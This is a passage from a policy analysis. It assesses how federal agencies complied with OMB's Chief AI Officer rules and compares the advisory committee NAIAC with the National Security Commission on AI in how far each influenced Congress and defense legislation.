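Wang and colleagues checked agencies' compliance and found that by October 20, 2024, 80 of 266 agencies (30 percent) had publicly named a Chief AI Officer. Among the biggest agencies, 33 of 35 had done so. The overall figure is low partly because it was unclear whether bureaus inside a department needed their own officers. Among parent agencies alone, 76 percent had named one.

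Of the 80 officers, 71 also held posts such as chief information officer or chief data officer, and only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government. The committee had allowed for such dual roles, but only with enough resources. About 65 percent of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budget proposals. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 for the officer's work, excluding the Defense Department, which sought $435 million for its much larger digital and AI office.

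Agencies did better at producing the required documents. M-24-10 told each one to publish a plan for complying or a statement that it did not use AI covered by the rules, and 30 of the 35 biggest agencies (86 percent) did so. Wang and colleagues put the figure at 12 percent for a similar requirement in a 2019 executive order. Ho took part in the study, so it is not an entirely outside assessment, but its counts come from public documents that others can check.

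In April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memo kept the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards and the inventories, even though Trump had revoked the executive order that called for M-24-10. The Chief AI Officer post survived under a president who opposed much of Biden's AI policy, which suggests that it had support well beyond the committee.

OMB also merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI". It kept the requirements for impact assessments, testing, human oversight and appeals for these uses, but dropped the opt-out and the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

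The change on commercial products survived in a weaker form. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) called it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf AI separately. It let agencies report such uses in consolidated form, but not omit them entirely.

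## Did it influence Congress, and did the National Security Commission on AI achieve more?

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The committee also claimed some influence on Congress. In its second annual report, NAIAC said it was encouraged "to see our work cited as a foundation" for the Future of AI Innovation Act. Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the bill on April 18, 2024.

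AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the bill as introduced, which never mentions NAIAC. The Senate Commerce Committee credited NAIAC in a press release, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, which states that provisions of the bill "were drafted based on recommendations from NAIAC reports" but identifies only one of them, on research collaboration between countries.

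Even so, this is better evidence of influence than any NAIAC has for the executive order. The people behind the bill named NAIAC as a source, which neither Biden's order nor OMB's explanation of M-24-10 did. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the credit when her committee approved the bill that July. She had a reason to be generous, since the release traces NAIAC to an earlier bill by her and Young, and crediting it also promoted their own past work.

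The bill's research provision is much weaker than what the committee had asked for, a multilateral institute with its own funding. Section 112 would have told the director of the National Science Foundation to support "bilateral and multilateral collaborations" using the foundation's existing programs, without creating an institute or providing any money.

Most of the bill concerned other things. It would have:

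- written the AI Safety Institute into law, to develop voluntary standards and tests, with no new enforcement powers
- set up testbeds with the national laboratories, where companies could have their models evaluated
- had officials choose 20 datasets for the government to create or improve, for training and evaluating AI
- required at least three prize competitions or similar research investments
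- ordered a study of federal rules that hold back AI innovation

NAIAC had backed the institute too, but only after the administration announced it. In November 2023 the committee asked for a pilot system through which developers, deployers and users could report harm from AI. The bill would have had the institute develop tools and voluntary guidelines to help agencies track such incidents. This provision may well reflect NAIAC's influence too, though neither side seems to have claimed a link and the bill left out the reporting system itself.

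The bill never became law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote, as MeriTalk later noted. The sponsors hoped to attach it to a bill that Congress had to pass, but that year's defense act omitted it after objections from a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The official print of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that Cantwell reported it to the full Senate on December 18, 2024, with the whole text replaced. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

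The same four senators reintroduced the bill on February 26, 2026. By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The sponsors credited NAIAC in the same words as before and added that the new version reflected priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). In July 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the tracker PolicySoup (*Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Cruz now chairs that committee.

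### Other bills and reports

The House has its own bill to put CAISI into law, written by Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee advanced it on June 25, 2026, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026) lists ten bills the committee approved that day. Three of them overlap with NAIAC's advice: the CREATE AI Act, which would make the NAIRR permanent, and two education bills, the NSF AI Education Act and the LIFT AI Act.

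Like Biden's NAIRR pilot, the CREATE AI Act is weak evidence of NAIAC's influence, because the committee was endorsing someone else's plan.

There is little evidence that NAIAC influenced the education bills either. In November 2023 it recommended a national AI literacy campaign, including funding for formal education. Cantwell, who readily credited NAIAC for one bill, also sponsored the NSF AI Education Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved on the same day in 2024. But the committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, links NAIAC only to the Future of AI Innovation Act.

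In May 2024 the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap for AI legislation. The group urged Congress to reach, as soon as possible, the spending level that the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) had proposed, "at least $32 billion per year" for AI innovation outside defense. The senators cited the commission by name even though it had closed two and a half years earlier.

The House had a task force too, led by Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to Government Technology. With so many recommendations, resemblances to NAIAC's advice would be weak evidence that NAIAC influenced the report.

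None of these bills had become law when the House panel voted in June 2026, and the roadmap and the task force report were only advice. So the clearest sign of the committee's influence in Congress is part of one bill that has failed once and is still pending.

### How the commission worked

The NSCAI's record in Congress looks very different from the advisory committee's, partly because Congress designed the commission differently. Congress created it as a temporary body in a 2018 law. WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) gives an estimated annual budget of $5 million and a staff of 26. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

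The nominations gave the commission close ties to the lawmakers who write defense policy. According to the NSCAI's published list of commissioners, Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, and Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated Work. Leaders of the House Intelligence Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee nominated other commissioners.

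The commission also started giving advice early, explaining that waiting for a final report "was not an option". It began work in the spring of 2019 and published an initial report that July, followed by interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memorandums and a series of papers on COVID-19. According to the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report*, agencies lent the commission civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides worked closely with it.

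That 756-page report, delivered in March 2021, included draft executive orders for the White House and draft legislation that lawmakers could copy into bills. On March 12, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on the recommendations, where Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented their *Joint Written Testimony*.

The commission then stayed open for another six months, until October 1, 2021, to promote its recommendations. Executive director Yll Bajraktari said the commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

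### How many recommendations became law?

The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, which Congress passed in December 2020 and enacted over President Trump's veto on January 1. Former spokesperson Tara Rigler gave the same number to The Batch, an AI newsletter. Her examples included testing recruits for computational thinking, funding AI research outside defense, and training human resources staff to develop AI talent. In September 2021 the commission had put the figure at "over 19", according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

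The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), the same article that quotes Rigler, says that Congress wrote the commission's recommendations into "over 190 laws" in 2021. It attributes this to WIRED, but the WIRED article gives the count of 19, not 190, and describes the United States as having few laws specifically about AI. The most likely explanation is that someone added a zero to "over 19" and then mistook recommendations for laws. The commission had counted 19 recommendations in one law.

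The commission wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then leading the military's adoption of AI, to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the department's chief information officer. Section 232 of the act made that change, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). The commission may well have influenced this provision, because its request was specific and Congress acted on it quickly.

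The same act set up the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The commission had called for such a resource, but Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says it had "a leading role" in shaping the legislation. Both may have influenced it, but the commission can't take sole credit.

In 2021 Congress was considering two more of the commission's proposals for the next defense act. One would have required national security agencies and the armed services to have a full-time senior leader for responsible AI. The other called for formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from AI systems involving Americans. Neither appears in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), a section-by-section account of the AI provisions in the act Biden signed that December. Congress seems to have accepted the commission's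 ideas for speeding up military AI more readily than its ideas for restraining it.

### Making the Pentagon answer

The 2022 act did include a reporting requirement that would have been very useful to NAIAC. Section 247, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the secretary of defense to report to Congress every year for two years on the commission's recommendations about the Defense Department. For each recommendation, the report had to either set out a plan, a timeline and any extra resources needed to carry it out, or justify the department's decision not to. The secretary also had to brief the defense committees at least once a year on progress and funding.

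Recommendations that the department was "already implementing through a separate line of effort" had their own category, and the secretary had to justify putting a recommendation there. This roughly separated recommendations that only matched the department's plans from those that influenced them. An official who had planned a measure before the commission proposed it could say so, and Congress would not have to guess from dates and wording whether the commission had influenced it.

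Congress doesn't seem to have passed anything comparable for NAIAC. Even if the 1972 law entitled the committee to a reply, that reply didn't have to include a timeline or identify work already under way.

### Why did the commission do better in Congress?

| | Commission (NSCAI) | Committee (NAIAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Congress and the president | The president and executive branch, with reports also going to Congress |
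| Who chose the members | Mostly leaders of congressional committees | The secretary of commerce |
| Yearly resources | About $5 million and 26 staff | About $750,000, plus two full-time staff |
| First report | A few months after starting work | A year after the first meeting |
| Draft legislation | Supplied with the final report | None among the papers it listed in 2024 |
| Route into law | The annual defense act | No regular route |
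| Follow-up | Six months of promotion, then required Pentagon reports | Further papers and meetings, but no required response to each recommendation |

The defense act probably matters most. It is one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, and the fiscal 2026 version had nearly two dozen AI provisions. A proposal that would never get its own vote can become law as one of the act's hundreds of sections.

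The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), another temporary commission, which Congress set up to advise on cybersecurity, counted 25 of its recommendations in the same fiscal 2021 law. Two commissions on different subjects each got about 20 recommendations into one bill. This suggests that much of the NSCAI's success came from its type of organization and its route into law, and less from its particular ideas about AI.

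The route was also open to non-military measures. The fiscal 2021 defense act contained the National AI Initiative Act, which created NAIAC and ordered NIST's risk framework. But proposals get into a must-pass bill only if the lawmakers negotiating it accept them, as Cantwell and Young found in 2024.

The commission's larger budget probably helped too. It was roughly six times the committee's, so the commission could afford people to turn ideas into legal text, brief congressional aides and track what happened next. NAIAC's members were unpaid and had other jobs.

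### Limits of the comparison

Judging the two bodies only by laws passed would be unfair. NAIAC described the president and the executive branch as its "congressionally mandated audience", so Congress was never its main target. The commission's defense remit suited a defense bill. If a panel had a broad interest in civil rights, education and workers, fewer of its proposals would have fit in such a bill, however good its staff.

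The commission's figures have the same weakness as NAIAC's "Adoptions to Date". The commission did the counting itself, and its total of 19 includes any matching recommendations that the act would have included anyway and omits those Congress turned down. The commission worked closely with congressional aides, which makes its influence more plausible but also means that some ideas may have started with the aides.

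Rigler also credited the commission with the State Department's January 2021 decision to form a cyberspace bureau. That claim rests on her word, and confirming it would require evidence from the department about when it started planning the bureau.

Some critics thought the commission had too much influence. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for Pentagon contracts. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that it was an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" that might bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the industry, and that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them. Commissioners Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest,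 according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*.

These conflicts also make the commission's own influence harder to measure, since some of it may really have been the companies'.

Others objected to the advice itself. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission to get its documents, said the commission had pushed for more use of AI without recommending a comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people harmed by AI. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, the scholar Lucy Suchman questioned the premise that military dominance makes the country safer.

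The two bodies also had some links. Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as its chief executive. Bajraktari also served on NAIAC, but was no longer listed as a member by May 2024. A speaker from the project addressed the committee in August 2023.

The commission had already made at least one of NAIAC's most ambitious requests. In March 2021 the commissioners proposed an accredited, degree-granting academy to train technologists for government, and said that Congress was interested, according to Defense One (2021). Two years later the academy still did not exist, and NAIAC proposed it again. The commission's target of $32 billion in spending by 2026 also had not been met when the senators took it up in 2024. Even with draft laws and powerful sponsors, the commission had more success in changing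 the Pentagon's organization than in securing a new university or a large increase in spending.
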